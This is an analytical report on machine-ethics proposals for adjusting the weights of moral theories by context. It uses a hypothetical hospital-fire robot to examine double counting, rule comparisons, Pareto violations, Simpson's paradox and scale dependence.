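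Novelty and uncertainty also tend to occur together, because the consequences of a situation nobody anticipated are often hard to predict. The ambulance case is easy only because its consequences are obvious, whereas a hospital fire during a blockade might count against both views at once.

Supererogation means doing more good than morality requires, such as diving into a stormy sea to save a stranger. Szabo and Modgil suppose that people in a survey want a self-driving car in a tunnel to swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, rather than hit three pedestrians. In the real tunnel, the car can also slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. They say that utilitarianism still favours the sharp swerve but that morality no longer requires it, so utilitarianism should arguably lose weight. As they describe the case, it isn't clear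 that utilitarianism favours the swerve, because a probable death seems worse than the injuries. Even if it does, the extra option changes how the swerve should score on views that limit how much sacrifice morality can demand, without making the utilitarian calculation any less accurate.

### Counting the same doubt twice

An obvious objection to lowering utilitarianism's weight when consequences are uncertain is that a utilitarian score should already reflect the uncertainty. A utilitarian who doesn't know how long the blockade will last would not score the insulin as if patients were certain to need it. The standard formula, as Podgorski sets it out, multiplies the credence in each theory by the action's expected value according to that theory. The expected value already includes doubt about the facts, so reducing the weight because of the same doubt counts it twice. Szabo and Modgil do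 not discuss this objection.

For example, suppose that the insulin will save twenty people if the blockade lasts and nobody if it ends, and that FROBO treats the two as equally likely. The left-hand room then has a utilitarian score of 10 and the right-hand room has 1, so the left leads by 9. Suppose also that deontology puts the right-hand room 12 points ahead on the same scale, and that the weights are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. The left-hand room wins by 5.4 to 4.8. It would have had 11.4 if the blockade had been certain to last, so doubt about the blockade has already cut its score by more than half. If an engineer also lowers utilitarianism's weight to 0.5 because of the same doubt, and raises deontology's to 0.5, the right-hand room wins by 6 to 4.5.

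Theories of choice under uncertainty usually distinguish how certain someone is of a belief from how good an action would be if the belief were true, as Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, explains. FROBO's case involves both, along with a question about its own competence:

| Question | What the answer should change |
|---|---|
| Is utilitarianism correct? | Utilitarianism's credence |
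| How many people would the insulin save? | The stakes in the utilitarian score |
| Will the blockade last? | A probability in the utilitarian score |
| Do FROBO's hurried forecasts exaggerate? | The score if possible, otherwise perhaps the weight |

The last question suggests the best reply to the objection. An expected value accounts for uncertainty properly only if the probabilities are sound and the calculation covers the outcomes that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral uncertainty notes that maximising expected utility may seem infeasible in ethics because even ordinary choices have complex effects. A robot with seconds to decide may leave out most of those effects, so its score can be biased (wrong in a predictable direction) as well as uncertain. If FROBO estimates a probability of 50% when a better analysis would give 10%, its expected value doesn't account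 for that error.

Suppose tests show that FROBO's hurried forecasts make the utilitarian lead three times too large on average. Dividing the lead of 9 by three gives 3, and the right-hand room wins by 4.8 to 1.8. Under MEC, an engineer could instead keep the original scores and change the weights to one-third for utilitarianism and two-thirds for deontology, which gives 8 to 3, the same ratio. The new weights correct an error that the scores had not been adjusted for, so they don't count anything twice.

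This reply justifies less than Szabo and Modgil propose. It requires evidence that the errors are systematic. In their story, the reader learns that FROBO's forecast was wrong, but FROBO does not, and one mistaken forecast does not establish a bias. If hurried forecasts instead usually underestimate how many people need the insulin, utilitarianism should get more weight under pressure, not less.

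A parliament that uses Nash bargaining would not need this correction if the exaggeration affected all of a view's scores equally. Multiplying them all by three leaves the bargain unchanged, so the view gains no extra influence that a lower weight would need to offset. A stronger reason to cut the weight is that hurried forecasts may rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose a utilitarian delegate has to back one of two rooms, and the forecast identifies the better one with probability *q*. If the amount at stake is the same whether the forecast is right or wrong, her expected gain from getting her way rather than tossing a coin is proportional to 2*q* − 1. At *q* = 0.5 that gain is zero, so she can expect to lose nothing on this decision if her influence goes to a view with a reliable verdict.

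When a machine can correct a theory's score, doing so is more direct than changing the theory's weight. Podgorski recommends correcting the score even in a case where facts and moral theories are entangled. An honest angel who knows what is good brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows that the box holds either an azzip or a buzzip, and she thinks each equally likely. She also gives equal credence to Theory A, on which releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2, and Theory B, on which the values are reversed. Opening the box therefore has an expected value of −0.5 on both theories, so by the standard formula she should leave it shut. That is plainly wrong, given the angel's promise. If Theory A is true, the angel must have brought an azzip, and if Theory B is true, a buzzip. Podgorski therefore calculates each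 theory's score with the probabilities Heloise would have if that theory were true. Opening the box then scores 1 on both theories, and each keeps its weight of 0.5.

### Surer on some issues than on others

People can also be uncertain about individual moral questions. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, a guest essay for an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives examples such as how much we owe to needy strangers and whether people who will live in the future count equally with those alive now. A health official might be 90% confident that she should buy whichever vaccine saves the most lives, but only 40% confident that a doctor should break a promise whenever this would do slightly more good. If a view's weight should equal her confidence in its answer to the question at hand, utilitarianism gets a weight of 0.9 in the first decision and 0.4 in the second. This argument would apply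 even to someone with unlimited time to calculate.

Probability theory limits how far such weights can vary. Utilitarianism implies both answers, so the official can't be less confident in either answer than she is in utilitarianism as a whole. If her credence in the whole theory is 0.3, she may give it more weight than that on vaccines, but never less on any question. If she divides all her credence between utilitarianism at 0.6 and a deontological theory at 0.4, her confidence in the utilitarian answer must be exactly 0.6 on every question where the two disagree. So her weights can vary only if she gives some credence to the possibility that neither theory is right about everything.

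Moral pluralists think this does happen. W. D. Ross held that there are several "prima facie" duties, such as gratitude, which always count but can give way to a duty that is more important in the circumstances. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, goes further and argues that a consideration can be a reason for an action in one case, no reason at all in another, and a reason against it in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark, whose humor can be a reason to make it at one moment and a reason not to at another. If reasons work like this, a principle such as "do what makes people laugh" has no constant weight.

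In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) objects that Dancy's examples do not involve ultimate reasons. A joke may be worth telling because it will give pleasure, or not worth telling because it will hurt someone, but pleasure and hurt count the same way in both cases. Crisp thinks it is hard to deny, for instance, that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Sally's holiday fits this objection, since she can care just as much about comfort while the hotel gets a lower score. Dancy can resist the objection because he holds, in *Are there organic unities?* (2003), that even intrinsic value can vary with context. On that view, comfort or pleasure could itself be worth less in some situations, regardless of its effects.

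Particularism would justify more variation than the other grounds, but it offers little help to an engineer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version of particularism treats moral principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need and that might lead her into error. A convinced particularist would presumably be just as suspicious of a rule that turns features of a situation into weights. She would want a good judge to look at each case, not a parliament of general theories. Most philosophers think such a judge is constrained by supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. So if a machine changes its weights from one case to the next, someone should be able to point to a difference in the facts.

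### A different group of people

Weights can vary for a simpler reason if they measure how many people hold each view, as they do for Szabo and Modgil. Suppose a view's weight should equal its support among the people a decision affects. Different decisions affect different groups, and moral views are more common in some groups than in others, so the weights should differ between decisions even if nobody has changed their mind and no theory has become harder to apply. For example, a machine that serves two towns would use each town's own figures. This extends Szabo and Modgil's approach, which starts from a single population and adjusts its weights by circumstance.

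A utilitarian score measures how an action affects people and does not depend on how many of them are utilitarians, so nothing is counted twice here. The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. Suppose that 70% of the people in FROBO's hospital want machines to follow rules, while 60% of the country's diabetics want them to weigh consequences. If only the people in the hospital count, deontology has a weight of 0.7. If all the diabetics who may need the insulin count as well, and they far outnumber the people in the hospital, its weight falls to about 0.4. The choice of whom to count may therefore determine which room FROBO saves.

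Moral views also differ on who counts as affected by a decision. Kira's Animal Welfare view counts clams among those affected by her dinner, and Human Welfare does not. A utilitarian may want to count future people. Neither clams nor future people can be surveyed. A parliament can't decide who counts without circularity, because it needs its weights before it can vote. Somebody has to make that choice on other grounds, such as the law or an institution's existing responsibilities.

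This argument does not support any of the four factors on Szabo and Modgil's list, because smoke in a corridor or a slow processor does not change who lives in the town.

### What people do when outcomes are uncertain

Researchers could also survey people about dilemmas with unclear consequences. If a machine should judge as the people it serves would, and those people rely less on utilitarian reasoning when outcomes are uncertain, the machine should give utilitarianism less weight in such cases.

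Szabo and Modgil cite one experiment to support the claim about people. In *Ethics Under Uncertainty*, Kortenkamp and Moore (2014) gave 140 college students dilemmas in which killing one person would save many. The students rated the killing as less appropriate and less moral when the consequences were uncertain than when they were certain. That alone doesn't show a change in weight, because uncertainty also changes the expected number of lives saved. But in a follow-up experiment, neither the change in expected value nor a desire to avoid the worst case could entirely explain the result.

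What remains might reflect the students relying less on utilitarianism or not believing the consequences described to them. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, tested how far people believe such descriptions. In one dilemma, a truck driver can swerve into a bystander to avoid hitting a car with five people inside. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent companion off a cliff. In their first study, 82% judged killing the one person morally better in the truck case, compared with 47% in the hostage case.

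In a second study, with 401 people, the instructions stated who would die and who would not, but participants still had doubts. On average, they put the chance that the people who were supposed to survive would do so at roughly 68% in the truck case and 40% in the hostage case. Once Shou and Song adjusted for these estimates, the difference between the two dilemmas was no longer statistically significant. A person who refuses to push her companion may therefore be reasoning about consequences and doubting that the gangster will keep his word, so her refusal is not evidence that she gives utilitarianism less weight. Doubt does not fully explain the refusals, however, because nearly all the participants who chose not to kill had given estimates that implied killing would leave more people alive on average. Shou and Song suggest that some people hold "protected values", which they will not trade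 against a better outcome.

Better surveys could separate these explanations by asking respondents how likely they think each outcome is and, separately, how much the outcomes should matter. Only a change in the second answer would support a change in weight. This approach builds on Theisen's finding that people's moral uncertainty has two dimensions, which closely match philosophers' distinction between doubt about facts and doubt about values.

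Even then, someone would have to decide which changes a machine should copy. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that their adjustment rules describe how people take context into account, or that machines ought to use them. Bartels (2008) presents evidence that people react more deontologically when the context draws their attention to broken rules, and less so when it draws attention to costs and benefits. A machine that copied this pattern would give deontology more weight whenever a report of a fire mentioned a broken safety rule, even if the danger to the people inside was the same.

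## How are context-dependent weights calculated?

A machine needs a formula to calculate a view's new weight from facts about the machine's situation. Szabo and Modgil give two such formulas, meant only as simple examples, and definitions general enough to cover many others.

### From features to weights

The calculation starts with a base weight *c*(*t*) between 0 and 1 for each view *t*, and the base weights add up to 1. A contextual feature *g* then assigns a number *g*(*x*, *t*), above 0 and at most 1, to each pair of an action *x* and a view *t*. A value of 1 means that some fact of the situation, such as a shortage of time, does not make the view's verdict on that action less reliable, while a value near 0 means that it makes the verdict very unreliable. Szabo and Modgil exclude 0 so that no feature can completely remove a view's influence.

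A context is a list of features, *g*₁ to *g*ₘ. An adjustment function takes the base weights and the context, and returns a credence profile, which is a separate set of weights for each available action.

FROBO, the robot in the burning hospital, starts with base weights of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Its context contains one feature, resource bounds. FROBO had to guess how badly the country will need the insulin in the left-hand room, so the utilitarian verdict on that room gets 0.1. It can accurately predict that going right would save one patient, so the utilitarian verdict on the right-hand room gets 1. Deontology's single rule requires no forecast, so its verdicts on both rooms get 1.

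The product rule multiplies a view's base weight by all its features:

*c*ₓ(*t*) = α × *g*₁(*x*, *t*) × … × *g*ₘ(*x*, *t*) × *c*(*t*),

where α is whatever number makes the weights for action *x* add up to 1. For the left-hand room, utilitarianism gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and deontology gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Dividing both by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.13 and 0.87.

The minimum rule takes the smallest number among the features and the base weight:

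*c*ₓ(*t*) = α × min(*g*₁(*x*, *t*), …, *g*ₘ(*x*, *t*), *c*(*t*)).

For the left-hand room, this gives 0.1 and 0.4 before rescaling, and 0.2 and 0.8 after it.

| View | Base weight | Left room, product rule | Left room, minimum rule | Right room, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Deontology | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Deontology's weight for the left-hand room at least doubles, even though its verdict is no more reliable than before. The weight rises only because the weights must add up to 1.

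Szabo and Modgil then apply MEC, using each action's own weights. The left-hand room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and the right-hand room scores 0 and 3. Under the minimum rule, the left-hand room's total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 and the right-hand room's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO goes right.

FROBO would have gone right without any adjustment, because the base weights give totals of 0.6 for the left-hand room and 1.2 for the right. The adjustment changes the decision only if the right-hand room's deontology score is lower. If that score is 1 instead of 3, for example, FROBO goes left under the base weights, by 0.6 to 0.4. Under either rule it goes right, because the left-hand room's total falls to 0.2 or 0.13. This closer case is a better test of the rules, and the report uses it again below.

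### Counting the same feature twice

The product rule has the form of Bayes' rule. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (Langley and Sage, 2013) describes a simple program for sorting cases into classes. It multiplies each class's frequency by the probability of each observed attribute given that class, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Replacing the classes with views and the conditional probabilities with contextual features gives the product rule. FROBO's odds on utilitarianism fall from 1.5 to 0.15, as they would if it had observed something ten times more likely under deontology than under utilitarianism.

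Being in a hurry is not evidence against utilitarianism, so FROBO has made no such observation. One could instead interpret the feature as the probability that FROBO has estimated a view's verdict soundly. A view's base weight times its feature is then the probability that the view is correct and that FROBO's estimate of its verdict is sound. After rescaling, this becomes the probability that the view is correct, assuming that FROBO's estimate of the correct view's verdict is sound. For the left-hand room, that assumption has a probability of only 0.46, but the rule treats it as certain.

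Multiplying the features is also legitimate only if they are independent. Langley and Sage point out that if one feature repeats another, it enters the product squared and has twice the influence of each of the others. In their example, a case belongs to class A if it has at least two of three features. The program learns this rule easily, but when the data include a duplicate of one feature, it always misclassifies one of the eight possible cases, however many examples it trains on.

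*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a statistical model of the evidence for consciousness in AI systems. Treating correlated indicators as independent can count the same evidence twice, which the paper illustrates with Wittgenstein's man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy to check it. The model still treats its indicators as independent, because including correlations would make it harder to compute and would require many more numbers that nobody knows how to set.

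Szabo and Modgil's list of features makes the same mistake easy to make. They call uncertainty "closely related" to resource bounds, and in FROBO's case the two are nearly the same, since the robot is unsure about the blockade largely because it has no time to work out what will happen. If an engineer enters both at 0.1, the product rule gives utilitarianism 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006 against deontology's 0.4. Utilitarianism's weight for the left-hand room drops from 0.13 to about 0.015, even though FROBO's information hasn't changed.

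Langley and Sage's remedy is a program that selects attributes by adding one at a time, stopping when any further addition would make it less accurate on the training cases. In tests across six domains, it clearly beat the original program on the three where they had suspected redundant attributes (congressional votes, mushrooms and chess endgames) and did about as well on the others. But this method needs cases with known answers, which are hard to find for moral dilemmas.

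The minimum rule handles duplicates better, because a second 0.1 doesn't change the minimum. But it also ignores separate reasons for doubt. If FROBO's forecast is hurried and its smoke sensor happens to be broken, two features of 0.1 have no more effect than one.

The minimum rule protects against duplicates only if the machine processes all the features at once. Suppose FROBO adjusts its weights to 0.2 and 0.8, then receives the duplicate and applies the rule to those new weights. It gets 0.1 and 0.8, which rescale to about 0.11 and 0.89. A machine that learns about its situation gradually would therefore have to keep the base weights and recalculate from them each time. The product rule gives the same answer whether the machine processes the features together or one at a time.

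### Comparing support with reliability

Szabo and Modgil misleadingly call the minimum rule "risk-averse" and the product rule "risk-neutral". They think high features can make up for low ones in a product but not in a minimum. But no feature exceeds 1, so multiplying by more features can never raise a view's product, and before rescaling the product is never larger than the minimum. In FROBO's case, the product rule cuts utilitarianism's weight more than the minimum rule does.

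Under the product rule, only low features for rival views can offset a low feature for one view. If deontology's verdict on the left-hand room also had a feature of 0.1, the two reductions would cancel and the weights would return to 0.6 and 0.4. That seems reasonable, since there is then no reason in the situation to trust one view's verdict more than the other's.

The minimum rule would give each view 0.5 instead, because it caps both at 0.1. It would do the same if the base weights were 0.9 and 0.1, so a view that a tenth of the population holds would get half the influence merely because everyone's verdicts had become equally doubtful.

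Mild doubts, however, may have no effect. A feature value of 0.7 does not lower a base weight of 0.6. A value of 0.5 would lower utilitarianism's weight but not deontology's, which is already below 0.5. These results all come from comparing how many people support a view with how reliable its verdict is, as though the two were amounts of the same thing.

### Splitting a view

The cap also makes the minimum rule's result depend on whether a view is counted as one or several. Suppose FROBO's utilitarians belong to two schools, which differ slightly about what well-being is but agree about this fire. Each school gets a base weight of 0.3. For the left-hand room, the minimum rule caps each school at 0.1 and leaves deontology at 0.4. After rescaling, the two schools together have a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one-third, compared with 0.2 for undivided utilitarianism. The product rule gives them 0.03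 + 0.03 = 0.06 before rescaling, the same as it gave utilitarianism as a single view.

| Equal versions of utilitarianism | Joint weight, product rule | Joint weight, minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

With six versions of utilitarianism, each has a base weight of 0.1, which the cap doesn't reduce, so together they have the full 0.6. In the closer variant of the case, where the right-hand room's total is 0.4, FROBO goes right if there are one or two versions of utilitarianism and left if there are three or more.

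Critics object that "my favourite theory" also depends on how one counts views, although under that rule splitting a view weakens it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that one can adopt a principle for counting theories. He and Olle Torpman had proposed treating two theories as versions of one only if the decider is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that real deciders would then have very little credence in any theory. Their example is Tracy, who is 98% confident in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. She does not know how much extra weight, so her 98% is divided among 98 versions that disagree in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism, with 2%, then becomes her favourite theory. Gustafsson answers that if the 98 versions obviously belong together, there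 must be a better principle for grouping them, which one can use instead.

Gustafsson and Torpman's principle would leave the minimum rule with little effect. Each of Tracy's versions has a weight of 0.01, so a feature would have to be below 0.01 to affect any of them. A coarser grouping would suit FROBO better. The resource-bounds feature measures how well one program forecasts consequences, so an engineer could put all the views that rely on the forecast into one group and apply the cap once to the whole group. Without some principle for grouping views, whoever lists them can protect one from adjustment by splitting it into enough parts.

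### One set of weights for each action

Both rules give FROBO different weights for the two rooms. Szabo and Modgil want this because the utilitarian estimate is unreliable for only one room. But FROBO has to compare the rooms. If it can't tell whether the insulin will save two hundred people or nobody, it can't tell which room is better on utilitarian grounds, even if it knows that the other room holds one patient. The comparison is about as unreliable as the worse of the two estimates, which is a reason to use one reduced weight for the whole decision.

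Separate weights also make MEC depend on where a view's scale starts. Suppose someone subtracts 3 from both of utilitarianism's original scores, perhaps by counting deaths instead of rescues. The scores become −2 and −3, so the left-hand room is still one point ahead. If FROBO used the base weights for both rooms, each total would fall by 1.8 and the decision would stay the same. With the minimum rule's weights, the left-hand room's total is 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4, and the right-hand room's is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so FROBO now goes left. The lower weight was supposed to reduce the influence of an unreliable argument for the left-hand room, but it raises that room's total because the score is now negative.

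MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend MEC for theories that are unit-comparable, meaning that the difference between two options on one theory can be expressed as a multiple of the difference on another. Weights that vary by action also require level-comparability, meaning that how good one option is on one theory can be compared with how good another option is on a second theory. In their earlier work on fanaticism, Szabo and colleagues assumed both kinds of comparability. This is a stronger assumption than unit-comparability alone, which many critics of MEC already reject. Even if it holds, action-specific weights can lead MEC to choose an option that every view ranks below the same alternative.

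Szabo and Modgil apply their weights to MEC, not to a bargaining parliament. Separate weights for each option would cause a further problem in a parliament, because Nash bargaining works without a common scale only if each view has the same exponent for every option. If utilitarianism has an exponent of 0.2 for the left-hand room and 0.6 for the right-hand room, making its gains ten times larger multiplies the left-hand room's product by about 1.6 and the right-hand room's by about 4. The outcome would then depend on the units in which each view keeps its scores, a problem the parliament was meant to avoid.

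An engineer could get a single set of weights by using each view's lowest feature across all the actions. Under the product rule, FROBO would then use weights of 0.13 and 0.87 for both rooms. However, a bad option could then change the choice between the others. If someone added a third room that no view favoured and whose consequences were even harder to predict, utilitarianism would lose weight in the comparison between the first two.

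### Where the numbers come from

Szabo and Modgil set the resource-bounds feature at 0.1 for illustration and give no method for measuring it. In the closer version of the case, FROBO goes left under the product rule if the feature is above about 0.44, and under the minimum rule if it is above about 0.27, so at 0.35 the two rules send it to different rooms. An engineer probably could not justify choosing 0.35 over 0.25 or 0.45 by reflection alone.

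The base weights do little to limit the effect of such guesses. Szabo and Modgil prove that under either rule, the right features can turn any set of base weights into any other set in which every view has some weight. Under the product rule, a feature of about 0.007 lowers utilitarianism's weight from 0.6 to 0.01 for the left-hand room, so a single number entered by an engineer could outweigh a survey of millions of people.

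Statisticians can learn weights from data with a method called stacking. They combine the predictions of several models, choosing the weights by how well the combination predicts observations that the models have not seen. Ordinary stacking uses the same weights for every input. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao et al., 2021) lets the weights vary, because different models can be good at explaining different kinds of cases. If the inputs fall into *J* categories and there are *K* models, the method estimates a *J* × *K* table of weights. Applied to moral views, it would produce one set of weights for each kind of situation rather than one for each action.

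Some categories will contain few observations, so estimating each row of the table separately gives erratic results. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes a remedy called partial pooling, which pulls the rows towards a common average. Suppose FROBO has trained in 200 hospital fires and two ship fires, and its forecasts failed in both ship fires. Separate estimates might give its forecasts almost no weight in ship fires. Partial pooling would reduce their weight by less, because two failures are weak evidence. If the statistician allows no variation between rows, the method reduces to ordinary stacking with fixed weights.

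Astronomers already use this approach. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) combines several models of stars and calculates the models' weights for each star from its measured properties. Each property has a coefficient, which the method estimates from data.

Coefficients like these could reduce the product rule's double counting. Under that rule, before rescaling, the logarithm of a view's adjusted weight is the logarithm of its base weight plus the logarithms of the features. Each feature has a fixed coefficient of 1, so duplicate features each count in full. If resource bounds and uncertainty always had the same value, a fitted formula could give each a coefficient of one-half, so that together they would count as one feature.

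Stacking scores models against observed outcomes, and nobody can observe which room FROBO ought to have chosen. An engineer could use people's judgements instead, as some existing systems do, but the weights would then reflect how well each view predicts people's answers, which may depend on how the researchers worded the question. She could also restrict the learning to things that FROBO can check. For example, hospital records would show how many diabetics later went without insulin, so she could compare FROBO's hurried forecasts with what happened and base the resource-bounds feature on the errors. These records could not supply the base weights or a value for supererogation, which has nothing to do with forecast accuracy.

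## Can context-dependent weights overrule a unanimous parliament?

Context-dependent weights can overrule a unanimous parliament if they differ from one option to another. Szabo and Modgil prove that such weights can lead a machine to choose an option even though every view prefers the same alternative to it. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which the group must strictly prefer one action to another if every view does. Social choice theorists usually treat the principle as foundational, and it is hard to give up in ethics. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider someone who chooses option A although every theory she takes seriously forbids A and permits option B. They think there is an important objection to her choice, even if A is right according to the true theory.

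### Both views prefer the left-hand room

In Szabo and Modgil's example, FROBO again has to choose between the insulin on the left and the patient on the right, but both of its views are now utilitarian. Under act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its own consequences, left scores 1 and right scores 0. Two-level utilitarianism applies established rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. A rule to save lives wherever possible covers the patient, so right scores 3. No rule covers the insulin, so FROBO has to calculate, and left scores 4. The base weights are 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for two-level utilitarianism.

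This FROBO has even less computing power than the earlier one, so every verdict that relies on its calculations gets a resource-bounds feature of 0.1. Only the two-level verdict on the right-hand room, which comes from a rule, gets 1. For the left-hand room, the product rule cuts both views equally, and the weights return to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right-hand room, they become 0.13 and 0.87. The totals are then:

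Left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

Right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

FROBO goes right, although each view puts the left-hand room one point ahead. Neither set of weights would have this result if FROBO used it for both rooms:

| Weights | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 for both rooms | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.13 and 0.87 for both rooms | 3.61 | 2.61 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 for left, 0.13 and 0.87 for right | 2.2 | 2.61 |

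Both rooms score high under two-level utilitarianism and low under act utilitarianism. The right-hand room wins because almost all of its total comes from two-level utilitarianism.

The minimum rule narrowly avoids the problem in this example. It gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the left-hand room and 0.2 and 0.8 for the right, so left wins by 2.5 to 2.4. If the feature for act utilitarianism's verdict on the right-hand room were 0.05 instead of 0.1, right would win under this rule too, by about 2.67 to 2.5.

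### The general result

Szabo and Modgil's theorem has two conditions. The first, inter-theoretic responsiveness, concerns the aggregation method. If one view's score for option *a* is higher than the same or another view's score for option *b*, the method must rank *a* above *b* under at least one credence profile. The second, context surjectivity, requires that for any base weights and any credence profile, some context turns those weights into that profile. As already noted, the product and minimum rules have this property.

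Suppose every view in a set prefers *b* to *a*, but one view scores *a* higher than another scores *b*. Responsiveness guarantees that some credence profile puts *a* ahead, and surjectivity guarantees that some context produces that profile. In that context, the method ranks *a* above *b* even though every view prefers *b*.

MEC is responsive because a weighted average can come arbitrarily close to any of the numbers in it. The weights for *a* can fall almost entirely on the view that scores it high, and the weights for *b* almost entirely on the view that scores it low. If those two scores differ by *d*, *a* gets the higher total as long as each total is less than *d*/2 from the score it approximates. In FROBO's case, two-level utilitarianism gives the right-hand room 3, and act utilitarianism gives the left-hand room 1. With 99% of the weight on each of those scores, the right-hand room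 gets 2.97 and the left-hand room gets 1.03.

The theorem shows that such contexts exist, but not that a machine will encounter them often. A reversal also requires the views' scores to overlap. If every view's score for *b* were higher than every view's score for *a*, no weights could reverse the order, because a weighted average never lies outside the range of the numbers in it.

### The Berkeley defence

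Szabo and Modgil argue that the violation is not a problem. They interpret it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when someone combines the groups. Their illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil say that women had the higher admission rate in every department. That overstates the case, since men did slightly better in some, but two of the largest departments show the pattern clearly:

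| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 62% of 825 applicants | 82% of 108 applicants |
| Department F | 6% of 373 applicants | 7% of 341 applicants |
| Both together | 45% | 25% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a much lower rate overall, because 69% of these men had applied to the lenient Department A, compared with 24% of the women. FROBO's case has the same structure, with moral views in place of departments, scores in place of admission rates, and the right-hand and left-hand rooms in place of men and women. The generous view has 87% of the weight for the right-hand room and 40% for the left-hand room.

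The arithmetic is the same, but it does not determine which comparison to act on. At Berkeley, the departmental figures were the better guide to discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that men's higher overall admission rate did not show that any department had discriminated against women. If FROBO's case is similar, FROBO should trust the comparison within each view and go left.

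Sometimes the overall average is a better guide than the averages of separate groups. The average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but it fell within every group of students with the same high-school grade. Grade inflation can explain this, because it moves the best B students into the A group, where they are among the weakest. Someone who looked only at the separate groups would wrongly conclude that students were getting worse.

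An appeal to Simpson's paradox therefore needs a further reason to trust the total. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) examines when such a reason exists. The statistician Savage proposed that if someone would buy a property knowing that the Democrat had won an election, and would also buy it knowing that the Republican had won, he should buy it before the result is known. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found an exception. Suppose the buyer thinks that his purchase would help the Democrat win, and he expects the Democrat to be a disaster for the city. He would still buy after the election, whoever won, but he has a good reason not to buy before it.

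Colin Blyth, who gave Simpson's paradox its name, devised a betting game with the same feature, and it also works with the Berkeley figures. A bettor chooses whether to draw a man or a woman at random from the two departments' applicants, and she wins if Berkeley admitted that person. She should choose a man, which gives her a 45% chance of winning instead of 25%. But if she knew that the applicant came from Department A, she would rather bet on a woman, and the same is true for Department F.

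In both examples, the choice affects how likely the cases are. Buying the property makes a Democratic victory more likely, and drawing a man makes Department A more likely. Pearl therefore limits Savage's principle to acts that do not change the probabilities of the cases. Such an act is better overall if it is better in every case.

FROBO's choice meets that proviso, because going right does not make two-level utilitarianism any more likely to be true. If the weights are headcounts, a rescue could in principle change them by saving some of a view's supporters, but that would be a poor reason to give the view more weight in deciding on the rescue. Simpson's paradox explains how the totals can conflict with a preference that every view shares, but it does not justify following the totals.

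Szabo and Modgil also interpret the paradox as showing the limits of aggregation that ignores context. But MEC with fixed weights never produces this reversal.

### One set of weights for the whole decision

Pearl's proof relies on averaging the results of both acts with the same weights. The same reasoning applies to MEC. Suppose every view prefers *b* to *a*, and let *c* be any single set of weights. Then

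EC(*b*) − EC(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × (*t*(*b*) − *t*(*a*)), summed over all views *t*.

Every difference in brackets and every weight is positive, so *b* has the higher total, however the engineer chose the weights and however much they have changed since the previous decision. MEC can therefore use context-dependent weights and still respect unanimity within each decision, although a series of decisions may still leave every view worse off.

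If the weights differ between the rooms, the formula needs another term. Let *c*₁ stand for the weights for the left-hand room and *c*₂ for those for the right. The left-hand room's lead is

Σ *c*₁(*t*) × (*t*(left) − *t*(right)) + Σ (*c*₁(*t*) − *c*₂(*t*)) × *t*(right).

The first sum is the average strength of the views' preference for left, which is 1 in FROBO's case. The second sum involves only the right-hand room. It is that room's total under the left-hand weights minus its total under its own weights, or 1.2 − 2.61 = −1.41. This outweighs the first sum, so left trails by 0.41.

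### The zero-point problem

Because of that extra term, MEC's choice depends on where each view's scale starts, as it did in the earlier FROBO case. For many theories the starting point is arbitrary. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe theories whose choiceworthiness has an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding the same constant to all of such a theory's scores doesn't change what they represent.

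Suppose someone adds 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, so that left has 11 and right has 10. Act utilitarianism still puts left one point ahead, but left now wins by 8.2 to 3.9. Other harmless changes of scale also alter the result:

| Change to the scores | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Add 10 to both act-utilitarian scores | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Add 10 to both two-level scores | 6.2 | 11.3 |
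| Subtract 3 from both two-level scores | 1 | 0 |

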